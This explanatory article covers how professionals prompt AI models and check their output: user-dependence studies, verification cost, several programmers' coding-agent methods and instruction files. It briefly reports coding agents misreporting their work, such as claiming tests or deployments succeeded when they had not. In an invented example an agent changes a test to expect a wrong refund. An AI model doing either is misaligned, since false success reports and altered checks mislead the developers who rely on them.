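# How professionals learn to prompt AI models and check what they produce

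## Why results depend on the user, and what checking costs

Prompting means giving an AI model text and files, called the prompt, to get a result. Programmers, physicists, consultants and other professionals now do this for a good part of their technical work. They learn mostly by practice what to ask for, what to supply, what to check and when to work without the model.

The models discussed here are large language models, which companies train on very large bodies of text. They produce an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Context is everything the model can read when it answers, including the prompt, earlier messages, stored instructions and the results of searches or other tools. Apart from its context, the model has only what it learned in training, which stops at some date. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running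 commands and editing files as it goes, so its context fills with material the user never typed. Many agents begin work in a project by reading an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that contains what every session needs.

### Same model, different results

A large medical experiment shows how much the user matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios directly to three models and to 1,298 members of the British public, most of whom had one of the same models to consult. Given the whole scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that used search engines or whatever else they liked.

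The transcripts show that the loss occurred at two points. First, a relevant condition came up in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, users had to choose among the model's suggestions. About a third of those suggestions were correct, and the users' choices were little more accurate. The three models date from 2024, and a newer one may ask for missing symptoms more often, but it would still depend on users to report them.

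In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analyzed data on 667 people solving benchmark problems and found that the ability to solve problems with a model is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were good at inferring what someone else knows did better with the model but no better without it. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, some participants opened with "Help me answer this question" and did not include the question. The researchers measured people's ability to infer what others know but did not assign it, so it may stand in for another trait, such as care in writing. Either way, it is one part of prompting skill, which is the ability to choose suitable tasks, specify them, supply context and recover from failures.

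### What models get wrong

A model gap is something a model does not know or does unreliably, which the user must supply, avoid or check. One kind is missing or outdated knowledge. For example, SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, removed the histogram function from its main part and now sends users to the one in NumPy, a related library. A model trained before the change may well call the old function. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, most of them small or old, descriptions of 270 such changes and asked for code that used the new version. Of the answers that adopted the change, only 43% ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, 66% did.

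Newer models narrow this gap but don't close it. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 without search or other tools. Stating the library's version number in the prompt brought no measurable gain, but supplying the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. An agent could look up the documentation itself, but it has no reason to when an outdated call still runs.

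Results can also suffer when a prompt leaves out context that was never public. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the necessary data in the attached files. GPT-5's work got worse, and the model struggled mainly to work out the context.

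An ambiguous request often produces the same wrong answer every time the user reruns it, so identical answers are poor evidence that the request was clear. For example, "Return the maximum value of the list" is ambiguous when the list mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. In a case from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any type, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. The three models in the study settled on a single wrong reading across repeated runs for about 3%, 11% and 32% of the tasks in three standard coding tests, and did so far more often when the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vague.

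*How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting for ordinary users, notes that the same prompt can produce different responses on different attempts, and that a slight rewording can also change the response. In the medical experiment, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

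Finally, fluent wrong answers matter most for checking because they are as well written as correct ones. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by stating that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that they had not.

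### A poor prompt, missing context or an unsuitable task

A bad result leaves the user to decide what to change, and three faults can look the same from the outside.

A poor prompt leaves out what the user wants. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer at Google who selected a loop and typed "simplify this". The tool returned simpler code that behaved differently. A request to replace the loop with a more concise list comprehension (a one-line Python loop) kept the behaviour and produced the edit the developer wanted.

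When context is missing, the request is clear but the model lacks a fact it needs. Rewording the request doesn't help; the user has to add the file, the error message or the documentation. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) makes much the same distinction in developers' conversations with ChatGPT, separating unclear instructions from prompts that lack goals, earlier attempts, code or error logs.

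A task is unsuitable if using the model gives a worse expected result than doing without it. No prompt can fix this, so the remedy is to stop using the model for that task. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools many experiments on people working with AI, found that the strongest predictor of whether the AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with AI beat people without it by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger, but not where the person alone was stronger. So the same task can be unsuitable for an expert and suitable for a beginner, although the beginner may also be worse at spotting the model's errors.

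A rough way to tell whether the prompt, the context or the task is at fault is to imagine giving the prompt to a competent colleague from outside the project. If the colleague would ask what the request means, the prompt is unclear. If they would ask for a file, context is missing. If they could start work right away but the model still fails on repeated attempts, the problem is probably the task itself.

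How often the prompt is to blame depends on the setting. Nam and colleagues could repair about 60% of unsatisfactory edits by rewriting the prompt, but they could see the desired edit as they rewrote, which users cannot. Tang and colleagues studied whole sessions with agents and traced only 15% of episodes to a vague or inconsistent instruction. In 36%, the agent did not follow a clear instruction, and in 27% the researchers could not determine the cause from the log. The two findings are compatible because the prompts in Nam's study, which came from Google, were mostly a sentence of fifteen words or fewer, for a single edit. But a user who rewrites the prompt after every failure will often be changing something that did not cause the problem.

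Longer prompts can also reduce accuracy. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that are now old, found that accuracy on stated requirements could fall by 19% as the prompt listed more of them, while the models reliably met 41% of the requirements that nobody had stated.

### The cost of an answer

Verification is any step a user takes to find out whether an output is correct. It takes time, and that time belongs in any judgement of whether a task suits the model. One formula holds the main quantities:

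> Expected cost = prompting time + checking time + P(wrong) × [P(caught) × repair time + P(missed) × cost of a missed error]

P(wrong) is the chance that the output contains an error that matters. P(caught) is the chance that the check finds such an error when there is one, and P(missed) is 1 − P(caught).

In an invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With a model, prompting takes 5 minutes and checking takes 10. The output is wrong 30% of the time, and the check catches 60% of the errors. A caught error takes 60 minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up 240 minutes later. An error therefore adds an average of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 240 = 132 minutes. Because 30% of outputs are wrong, errors add about 40 minutes per task on average. The total is then about 55 minutes, which is five minutes less than doing the task by hand. If the user skips the check, the total is 5 + 0.3 × 240 =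 77 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

Changing one input at a time shows which number matters most.

| Input | Value in the example | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting time | 5 min | 52 min | 60 min |
| Checking time | 10 min | 50 min | 65 min |
| P(wrong) | 30% | 35 min | 94 min |
| P(caught) | 60% | 71 min | 33 min (at 100%, the maximum) |
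| Repair time | 60 min | 49 min | 65 min |
| Cost of a missed error | 240 min | 40 min | 83 min |

The error rate has the largest effect. At an error rate of 34%, using the model no longer saves time, and below about 9%, the ten-minute check takes more time than it saves. Prompting time has little effect, so a few more minutes on the prompt are worthwhile if they lower the error rate at all. The quality of the check matters nearly as much as the error rate. A check that caught only half the errors would bring the total to exactly 60 minutes. The harm from a missed error, third in the table, varies from task to task by far more than a factor of two. A wrong colour on a slide does almost no harm, while the harm from a wrong dose or a wrong figure in a contract has no obvious limit.

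The example makes manual work look better than it is by assuming it has no errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a fuller comparison that includes the errors left in the finished work with and without the model. In its illustration, two analysts use the same model to write the same brief, which would take ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst does better on time alone, but leaves the two wrong figures in place for whoever relies on the brief.

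On real tasks, reviewing a model's work uses up part of the time the model appears to save. In GDPval, the average task took an expert 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing a model's version took 109. GPT-5 produced its drafts about 90 times faster than the experts worked. But when Patwardhan and colleagues added the review, plus a complete redo whenever the draft did not beat the expert's own work, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster than working by hand. For the older GPT-4o the factor was 0.87, meaning that the work took longer than it would have without a model. A complete redo is a harsh assumption, and Lijo calculates that GPT-5's factor would be 3.56 if failed drafts took no time to fix. Even a perfect model with instant answers would reach only 3.7 if review still took 109 minutes. The OpenAI calculation also assumes that review catches every error, so it leaves out the consequences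 of missed ones.

The error rate is the input with the largest effect, and users must estimate it themselves by checking outputs. Under the standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, a user must check about 31 outputs of the same kind, and find them all correct, to say with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 9%, the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile in the example.

Results also depend on which check the user chooses. A check is independent if its result does not depend on the model that produced the output, as with a hand calculation, a comparison with the source document, or a test the user wrote beforehand. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a model writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user must also check whether they capture what the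 user wanted. If the model misreads the request, the same mistake can appear in both the code and the tests.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared checking an agent's work at intermediate points with checking only at the end, on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5% on average. Nearly all of the savings came from tasks where the error occurred early, which took about 29% less time. When the error occurred late, the extra checks made the task take slightly longer.

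Cheaper and faster models lower the first terms of the formula but not the checking term. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls with computing power while the cost of verifying it rises, because experts are scarce and the consequences of an error can take a long time to appear. The paper predicts that people will therefore use more output without verifying it. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, which gives the direction of the effect but does not measure how many people use unverified output.

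### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best evidence of cause. When researchers randomly assign who gets the model, as in the medical study, a difference between large groups is hard to explain by anything else. But the tasks are artificial and the models are ageing. The medical results, for example, appeared in February 2026 and concern GPT-4o. Experiments also give averages. Each person usually does a task only once, either with the model or without it, so researchers can't tell which particular tasks the model helped with.

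Surveys can cover work that outsiders cannot observe, including how often professionals check an output before using it. But they rely on respondents' memory and candour, and people are poor judges of their own speed. Lijo notes that developers in one timed trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

Usage records show what people did across very large numbers of conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 249,834 conversations and finds friction in roughly half of them. But the records miss what happens outside the conversation. Tang and colleagues could count a failure only if the developer complained about it in writing, so they missed errors that developers fixed in the editor without comment. In 91% of their episodes, the log does not show whether anyone solved the problem. Usage records also lack a control group. If long-standing users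 get better results, they may have improved with practice, or the people who got poor results may have given up.

Personal accounts give the most detail about method but the weakest evidence of a model's effect on the work. A practitioner can explain why they supplied one file and left out another, or what made them distrust an answer, and a reader can try the same thing the next day. But the practitioner chooses which episodes to publish and has no version of the project done without the model for comparison.

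## A programmer's published method: Simon Willison on coding with language models

Simon Willison is a programmer with more than 25 years of professional experience. He helped create Django, a framework for building websites, and maintains Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data. He has blogged about coding with language models since 2023 and usually publishes his prompts with the results. The fullest account of his method is *Here’s how I use LLMs to help me write code* (Willison, 2025), which he wrote for developers who had tried the models and been disappointed by the results.

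Willison thinks of a model as an over-confident assistant that looks things up very fast and never tires of tedious work. He also warns against judging it as you would a person. A colleague who made up a software library that doesn't exist would lose all credibility, but a model that does so may still do the next task well.

### The method in March 2025

Most of Willison's projects begin with open questions, such as whether the thing is possible and how best to build it. So he asks the model for options before he asks for code. For example, he asks which libraries the programming language Rust has for fetching web pages, and requests usage examples. If a user who hasn't stated their priorities asks for finished code straight away, the model picks an approach without taking those priorities into account. The list of options will leave out libraries newer than the model's training data, but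 this rarely bothers Willison because he prefers stable ones. When he needs something recent, he does the research himself.

He then supplies code, often by pasting his own files in at the start of a conversation, because the model has never seen them. One of his favourite techniques is to paste several complete working examples and ask for something that combines them. *Hoard things you know how to do* describes how he used it to build a web page that reads the text in scanned PDF files. He already had a few lines of code for one library that turns PDF pages into images and for another that extracts text from images. He gave both to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with a description of the page he wanted. The first answer worked, and a few follow-ups produced the final tool within minutes. The examples showed how to call each library, so the model did not have to rely on its training for that.

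For code he intends to release, Willison stops exploring and tells the model exactly what to write. He prefers to do this with a function signature, the line that gives a function's name, its inputs and the type of result it returns. In one published prompt, he gives the signature of a function that downloads a database and says it must check the announced file size before downloading, stop if the real file turns out larger than the limit, and confirm that the data are valid. The model then writes the body of the function. These detailed instructions avoid the ambiguity of a loosely worded request.

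Willison reports that Claude wrote the function in 15 seconds and that he would have needed most of fifteen minutes. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the 15 seconds exclude writing the prompt of about a hundred words and checking the result. The prompt also sets the size limit at 5 × 1025 × 1025 bytes, where he presumably meant 1024. The difference of about ten kilobytes is harmless, but tests based on the same prompt would not reveal the mistake.

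For complex tasks, Willison asks for a simple version first, checks that it works, and then extends it. The model doesn't have to handle a long list of requirements at once, and the working version stays in the conversation as an example for the next step. If something breaks, the user knows which addition broke it.

The training cut-off affects his choice of tools as well as his prompts. He favours libraries that are stable and popular enough to appear often in the training data. If he needs a newer one, he pastes in recent examples of its use.

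Willison runs everything the model writes. In a companion post, *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025), he argues that an invented function does little harm, because the program stops with an error the first time anyone runs it. He considers code that runs but does the wrong thing to be worse. Such code usually looks excellent, with sensible names and convincing comments, and neither reading it nor running automated tests can prove it is right, so the programmer has to use it and watch what happens.

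Finally, he starts a new conversation when the old one stops being useful, because the wrong answers and his complaints about them would keep influencing new replies. He gives no measurements to support this advice, but researchers have since tested it.

### One request worked through

The example request in Willison's later guide is for a Python function that extracts the headers from a markdown document. The request survives in the page's revision history (Willison (2026), in *Changes to Red/green TDD*). In markdown, a plain-text format, a header is a line that starts with one to six # signs and a space. The run below is invented but follows his steps.

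The user first asks for options, and the model suggests either scanning the text line by line or using a library that parses the whole format. The library would handle more unusual cases, but the user chooses the scan because they only want to index some personal notes. The model's training cut-off doesn't matter here because Python's basic text functions have hardly changed in years.

Next the user pastes in one of the notes as an example and gives the signature:

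`def extract_headers(text: str) -> list[tuple[int, str]]`

This means the function takes a text and returns a list of pairs, each with a whole number and a piece of text. The user adds that the number is the header's level and that the pairs should follow the document's order. Without the signature, the model might have returned only the titles, or kept the # signs.

The simple version treats every line that starts with one to six # signs and a space as a header. In a test on the two lines "# Setup" and "## Usage", it correctly returns (1, "Setup") and (2, "Usage").

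Then the user runs the function on a longer note and finds a header called "install first" that isn't in the note's outline. The note contains sample Python code, in which a # sign begins a comment, and the function has treated a comment as a header. There is no error message, so the user notices only because they know the note's headers.

The user turns the case into a test, using a document with the two headers and, between them, a code sample containing that comment. The function should return two pairs but returns three, so the test fails. The user asks the model to make the function skip code samples and runs the test again. If it still fails after two attempts, the user opens a new conversation with only the signature, the current function and the failing test. The check is independent because the expected answer came from the user's own reading of the note.

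### A half-hour project

Willison also published a complete session from a real project, a web page listing the history of every small tool on his site. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had just come out.

His first prompt asked for a script to collect the links from his commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each saved change. The script cut the links short, so he described what a complete link looks like. He then decided he wanted the full messages too and gave an example of the new format. A second script built the page but wrongly grouped all the changes to one tool under a single heading. He named the tool and described what he saw and what he had expected, and the agent fixed it. He did all of this by reading the output, without ever reading the code.

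Publishing the page was riskier, because Willison didn't know how to customise that part of the process. He started a fresh session and watched each step closely. The page went live, but he noticed two publishing jobs where he expected one. The old process was still running, and the new page was live only because its job happened to finish last. He stopped prompting, read some documentation, and changed a setting by hand.

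The two sessions took about 28 minutes and cost 79 cents, and the model was working for only about six of those minutes. His experience helped at the end, because anyone who looked only at the finished page would have seen nothing wrong. His own checks still missed stray formatting codes inside some of the links, which he found later and fixed in a further session that cost 11 cents.

### What changed once agents could run code

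By 2026 Willison normally worked with agents that run their own code. In an April interview for Lenny's Newsletter, he estimated that about 95% of the code he produced was code he had not typed himself. His new guide, *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison), keeps most of the old steps but changes where the effort goes. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, an agent that runs it gets the error and usually fixes it before the user sees it. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison says the human's part is to decide what to build, describe it in the right detail, give the agent suitable tools and verify the result.

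Willison now starts work on an existing project by telling the agent to run the project's tests. In *First run the tests*, he writes that this makes the agent work out how to run them, so it will almost certainly run them again after making changes. The number of tests also gives the agent a rough idea of the project's size.

For new code, Willison asks the agent to use "red/green TDD" (test-driven development). The agent writes the tests first, confirms that they fail, and then writes code until they pass. Willison explains in *Red/green TDD* that the failing run matters because a test that passes before the code exists can't show whether the code works. But tests that the agent writes for its own code are not an independent check.

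Willison wants to see a feature working before he releases it, and he has agents try it out too. *Agentic manual testing* describes agents that open a web page in an automated browser and examine screenshots, often finding problems that the tests missed. Willison also built Showboat, a tool that runs each of the agent's commands and records the real output in a document. He designed it to discourage agents from writing down the intended result instead.

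Willison's prompts got shorter as agents became able to fetch their own context. In *Adding a new content type to my blog-to-newsletter tool*, he wanted the tool to include a new kind of short post. He told the agent to download his blog's code for reference, to include only posts with descriptions, as the blog's existing feed did, and to compare the finished newsletter with the blog's homepage. The agent's first attempt was exactly right. Mentioning the feed saved him from explaining the rule, and the homepage let the agent check its work against something the model had not produced.

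Willison is less settled on how much of the code to read. In *Anti-patterns*, he tells programmers never to send colleagues code they haven't reviewed. But in May 2026 he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026) that he no longer read every line, even in software for other people. He compared this to relying on another team's software without reading its code, but noted that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He wrote that each time code he hasn't read works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

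Another programmer, ezyang (2026), still reads every line, imagining having to write it and questioning the agent about anything surprising. Neither programmer reports how many errors got through, so we can't tell from their accounts which habit is better. In August, Willison (2026) defended his position by arguing that reading every line was never the most effective way to check a change. He and a colleague were much stricter with a security update to Datasette in September. For most of the problems, one of them produced a test that exposed the fault and the other produced the fix, so that both looked at each problem. Fixing the problems and reviewing the fixes took almost a week.

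### A specification by interview, and work done twice

Willison's method assumes that the user can say what the code should do. Harper Reed, another programmer, starts from a vaguer idea. In *My LLM codegen workflow atm*, Reed (2025) describes giving the model the idea and telling it, "Ask me one question at a time". Each question builds on his earlier answers. After the last question, the model compiles the answers into a specification covering requirements, data, error handling and a testing plan. The questions draw out information that the user has but would not have thought to include. Omissions of this kind hurt patients' first messages in the medical experiment.

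A second model, which reasons at length before answering, then turns the specification into small steps, with a prompt for each and a checklist. The preparation takes about 15 minutes. Reed gives the prompts to a coding model one at a time and runs the code after each. If a step fails, he passes the model the whole codebase and asks it to find the fault. For established projects, he plans one task at a time and leaves out unrelated files.

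Reed still gets lost when code arrives faster than he can follow it, which he calls being "over my skis". He at least has the written plan to check against. He also finds the workflow hard to use in a team, because the agents' changes conflict.

*Scaling Up LLM Codegen Workflows for Bigger Projects*, a reply to Reed, wrongly describes his workflow as a single prompt. But it reasonably warns that once a project has user accounts and several databases, trying to fit the whole system into one prompt leads to errors such as references to files that don't exist. Willison has moved towards Reed's approach. For one tool, Willison (2026) wrote the complete user documentation first and then had an agent build the software from it.

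Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp and, according to the Fragmented Podcast, a former AI sceptic, learned more slowly and deliberately. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Hashimoto (2026) tells programmers to stop using chatbots for serious coding, though his own first success was with one. He gave Gemini a screenshot of a menu from another program, and it reproduced the menu so well that he kept the result almost unchanged. On existing projects, though, chatbots often gave poor results, and copying code and error messages back and forth took him longer than doing the work himself.

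Agents disappointed him too at first. So he did his work by hand, then had an agent that could not see his solution redo it until its version was as good. He found this "excruciating", but he learned to give agents small, clear tasks, to separate planning from execution when a request was vague, and to give the agent a way to check its work. He also learned which tasks to keep for himself. By the end of this stage, he judged working with agents to be neither slower nor faster than working by hand.

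Hashimoto saw gains later, when he began starting agents on research at the end of the day and leaving the easiest problems to them while he worked on something else. He runs one agent at a time and turns off its notifications because interruptions disrupt his work. Willison, by contrast, told his interviewer that he can have four agents working in parallel. When Hashimoto's agent makes a mistake, he adds a line to the project's instruction file or writes a script to catch it next time.

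### Symptoms and remedies

The table lists failures these programmers describe. Where they don't give a test, the one in the table follows from the cause they name.

| Sign | Likely cause | Quick test | Remedy | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The code calls a library function that does not exist | The model's knowledge of the library is missing or out of date | Run the code; the error appears at once | Give the model the error message. If it keeps happening, paste in working example code, try another model or choose an older, more popular library | Willison |
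| Polished code runs but gives a wrong result | The model misread the request or missed a case | Try an input whose correct result you know | Describe what you saw and what you expected, and keep the case as a test | Willison |
| The same error remains after two corrections | Failed attempts clutter the conversation, you have misunderstood the problem, or the code has an older hidden bug | Put the problem, the current code and the error into a new conversation | If that works, continue there. If not, look for the cause yourself or finish by hand | Willison, ezyang |
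| The model succeeds on a toy case but fails on the real code | It lacks the files or data on which the real code depends | Add the relevant files and ask again | Use an agent that can read and run the project, and plan one small task at a time | Hashimoto, Reed |
| All the tests pass but the feature does not work | The tests miss the case, or would pass without the new code | Run the new tests without the change; they should fail | Try the feature by hand and turn each fault you find into a test | Willison |
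| The agent reports success without evidence | It may never have run the code | Run the code yourself | Have a tool record each command with its real output | Willison |
| The agent repeats a mistake in session after session | It keeps no memory of the correction | See whether the instruction file covers the mistake | Add a line to the file, or a script that catches the mistake | Hashimoto |
| You no longer understand what is happening in the project | Code is arriving faster than you can follow it | Compare the code with the written plan | Take a break, then return to small, tested steps | Reed |

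None of these authors says how many corrections to try before giving up, and two is only a convenient limit. Conffab's *AI-assisted development needs automated tests* recalls days in early 2023 when a model offered one broken fix after another and then went back to the first, which its author now sees far less often. A new conversation is a useful test because it rules out the old messages as a possible cause. If the error returns there, the user should look again at the problem or at the existing code.

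If a model succeeds on a toy example but fails on real code, it may be missing relevant files. If adding them doesn't help, the task may be too large for one session, or the model may be bad at that kind of task.

### Learning by low-stakes experiment

Willison's main advice to beginners is to play. He recommends trying absurd ideas on the models and "vibe coding", which means accepting what a model writes without looking at the code. Vibe coding is safe as long as a bug can hurt only the person who made the tool. By March 2025 he had built 83 small tools by prompting, and late in 2026 he put the collection at 244 (Willison, 2026). He learns something from each one about what the current models can do. He also records tasks that the models fail at, because a new model that succeeds at one has clearly improved.

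Such experiments are easier to justify when code is cheap to write. In *Writing code is cheap now*, Willison suggests that when a programmer's instinct is that something isn't worth building, they should give the task to an agent anyway and check the result ten minutes later, since at worst they will have wasted a little money.

But building small tools teaches only part of the skill. These tools have no older code to break and no colleagues who must maintain them, so building them shows little about the failures Hashimoto met on existing projects. In *Vibe engineering* (2025), Willison acknowledges that serious projects are hard even with agents, and that they benefit from the habits of senior engineers, such as planning, testing and careful review. Hashimoto's exercise is better preparation for that work because it uses real tasks and has a finished solution for comparison, but every task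 takes at least twice the effort.

### The limits of expert accounts

All these authors are experts who chose to use the models, persisted through poor early results, and chose what to publish. Programmers who gave up are missing from these accounts. Reed writes in *An LLM Codegen Hero's Journey* that people who hate the models and expect them to fail will not succeed. He may be right that persistence matters, but this claim makes his method hard to disprove, because anyone who fails with it might have lacked the right attitude.

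There is also no comparison group. Willison is certain that his half-hour page would have taken so much longer without a model that he probably wouldn't have built it. He therefore has no hand-built version to time, and programmers are known to misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Hashimoto came closest to a fair comparison by doing the same tasks first by hand and then with an agent. But he already knew the answer when he wrote the prompts, which should have helped the agent, and he reports no timings.

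Agreement among the accounts means less than it seems to, because the programmers read one another's work. Willison (2025) recommended Reed's workflow five days after it appeared, and Willison (2026) recommended Hashimoto's post on the day it was published. Hashimoto had read other programmers' advice before he rediscovered it himself. Their accounts are most reliable on points that readers can easily check, such as whether pasting in an example stops a model from inventing functions. They are much weaker evidence that the whole method saves time, or that it would work for a beginner.

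### Whether the skill can be taught

The authors believe that they can pass on some of the skill. Willison wrote his 2025 account to transfer his experience and intuition, and he blames part of other people's disappointment on the lack of guidance. Reed thinks that a newcomer could get through his own path, which began in 2023, much faster than he did. Teachers are using this material as well: a computer science course at the University of Washington hosts the opening chapters of Willison's guide, starting with *What is agentic engineering?*

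But they all put practice ahead of reading. Hashimoto got little from blog posts and videos until he had repeated his own work with an agent, and he found that he understood the same advice better when he discovered it for himself. Willison said that after two years he was still learning new tricks almost every day. He also thinks the models amplify existing expertise. His prompts for the half-hour page drew on decades of programming, and he expects that most people could not have built it the same way. He says his process would be entirely different in a field he knows almost nothing about, such as the innermost parts of the Linux operating system.

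## Instruction files: writing down what the model gets wrong

Much of what Willison, Reed and Hashimoto know about prompting is in their heads or on their blogs, so an agent starts work without it. An instruction file gives the agent part of that knowledge automatically. When Hashimoto adds a line after an agent's mistake, every later session starts with the correction, including sessions run by colleagues who never saw the mistake.

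### How the file reaches the agent

An instruction file, which researchers usually call a context file, is a markdown document in the project's repository, which stores the code and its change history. The file is normally in the top folder, and each agent looks for a file with a particular name. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) lists CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex, GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini and copilot-instructions.md for GitHub Copilot. AGENTS.md has since become a shared format that several agents read. Claude Code did not yet read it in February 2026, when the researchers collected their data, so many projects had a CLAUDE.md of a few lines that told the agent to read AGENTS.md.

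At the start of a session, the software around the model puts the file's text into the context, where it stays while the agent works. A line about sending email therefore adds to the cost of a session even when the session doesn't involve email.

The file also can't force the agent to do anything. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) treats as open questions how faithfully agents follow these files and whether they obey a ban better than a stated preference. If breaking a rule would do real damage, the programmer needs something that enforces it, such as a permission setting or a script that rejects the change.

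### From a failure to a line

A line is worth adding to the instruction file when the agent lacked a fact about the project that it could not easily find in the code, or has a habit that will cause trouble again. If the request was vague, the user should fix the request instead. After adding a line, the user tests it by repeating the task in a new session. If the agent makes the same mistake again, the wording may be unclear, or a script may be the better remedy.

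*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that every permanent line in an instruction file should be useful enough to justify the lasting burden it adds. A short, project-specific command may easily meet this standard, because it can save the agent several failed attempts at finding the right one.

Here is an invented file for a theatre's booking website:

```
# Theatre bookings
Website that sells seats for a small theatre. Written in Python.

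- Add packages with `uv add`, not `pip install`.
- Run only the tests for the part you changed, for example
  `uv run pytest tests/test_seats.py`. The full set takes 25 minutes.
- All prices are whole numbers of pence.
- Do not edit `app/generated/`. Change `schema.yaml`, then run
  `make generate`.
- We use version 3 of the mail library. Read `docs/mail-v3.md` first.
- If an existing test fails, report it. Do not change the expected result.
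```

Each line after the description has a failure behind it.

| Subject of the line | What the agent had done |
| --- | --- |
| Adding packages | It installed a package with pip, which did not add it to the project's list. The site worked on the programmer's computer but would not start on the server. |
| Running tests | It ran the full set of tests after every small edit, so a ten-minute job took two hours. |
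| Prices | It wrote a discount that returned 12.50, meaning pounds. The payment code charged the customer 12 pence. |
| Generated files | It fixed a bug in a file that another program writes. The next build overwrote the fix. |
| Mail library | It used a call from version 2. Version 3 accepted the call but dropped the attachment, so customers got emails without tickets. |
| Failing tests | It broke the refund calculation, then changed the test to expect the wrong refund. |

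Most of these lines state facts about the project and stay useful as long as those facts are true. The line about failing tests corrects the model's behaviour, so a later model may not need it. The programmer could replace the line banning edits to generated files with a script that rejects such edits. The file has no list of folders, because the agent can list them itself.

### What projects write

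Real files cover similar ground, usually at greater length. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 public repositories. Its classification of their contents found instructions for testing in 75.9% of files, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and descriptions of the project's architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8% mentioned security and 14.5% performance. The median file had about 335 words for Codex and 535 for Copilot. One project's file had 21 lines, while another's had 329 lines in 74 sections.

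The study also found that programmers revise these files often, in small steps, and mostly by adding text. This fits the habit of writing a line after each failure, but it also means old lines accumulate.

Instruction files were still unusual in established projects early in 2026. Galster and colleagues examined 32,564 well-maintained open-source projects, all begun before 2024, and found files or settings for coding agents in 2,853, or about 9%. Of those, 91% had an instruction file, and many had nothing else. Newer projects and companies' private code may be quite different.

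### Whether the files improve the work

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete more tasks with an instruction file than without one. The 138 tasks were bug fixes and new features that developers had already completed in 12 lesser-known Python projects, all with instruction files the developers had written. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once with no file, once with a file the agent had generated, and once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests.

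| Agent and model | No file | File written by a model | File written by developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the files had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The model-written files lowered success by about 2 points on these tasks and by half a point on 300 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test built from bug reports in popular Python projects. Neither drop was distinguishable from chance. The rise in average cost per task was much clearer, at 20% to 23% with model-written files and about 19% with developers'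 files.

The instruction files affected how the agents worked. Agents used uv, the package tool in the invented example, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, searched more and read more files, which explains the cost. Most instruction files included an overview of the code, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

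One comparison suggests why a general file adds so little. The researchers had an agent rewrite the SWE-bench task descriptions to be more precise, and GPT-5.2's success rate without any instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%. An ordinary user could not expect as large a gain, because the agent could see the finished solution, though it was told not to reveal it. Still, a clear task description helped far more than any file about the project. The 138 new tasks all came with such descriptions, so the instruction files had less to add.

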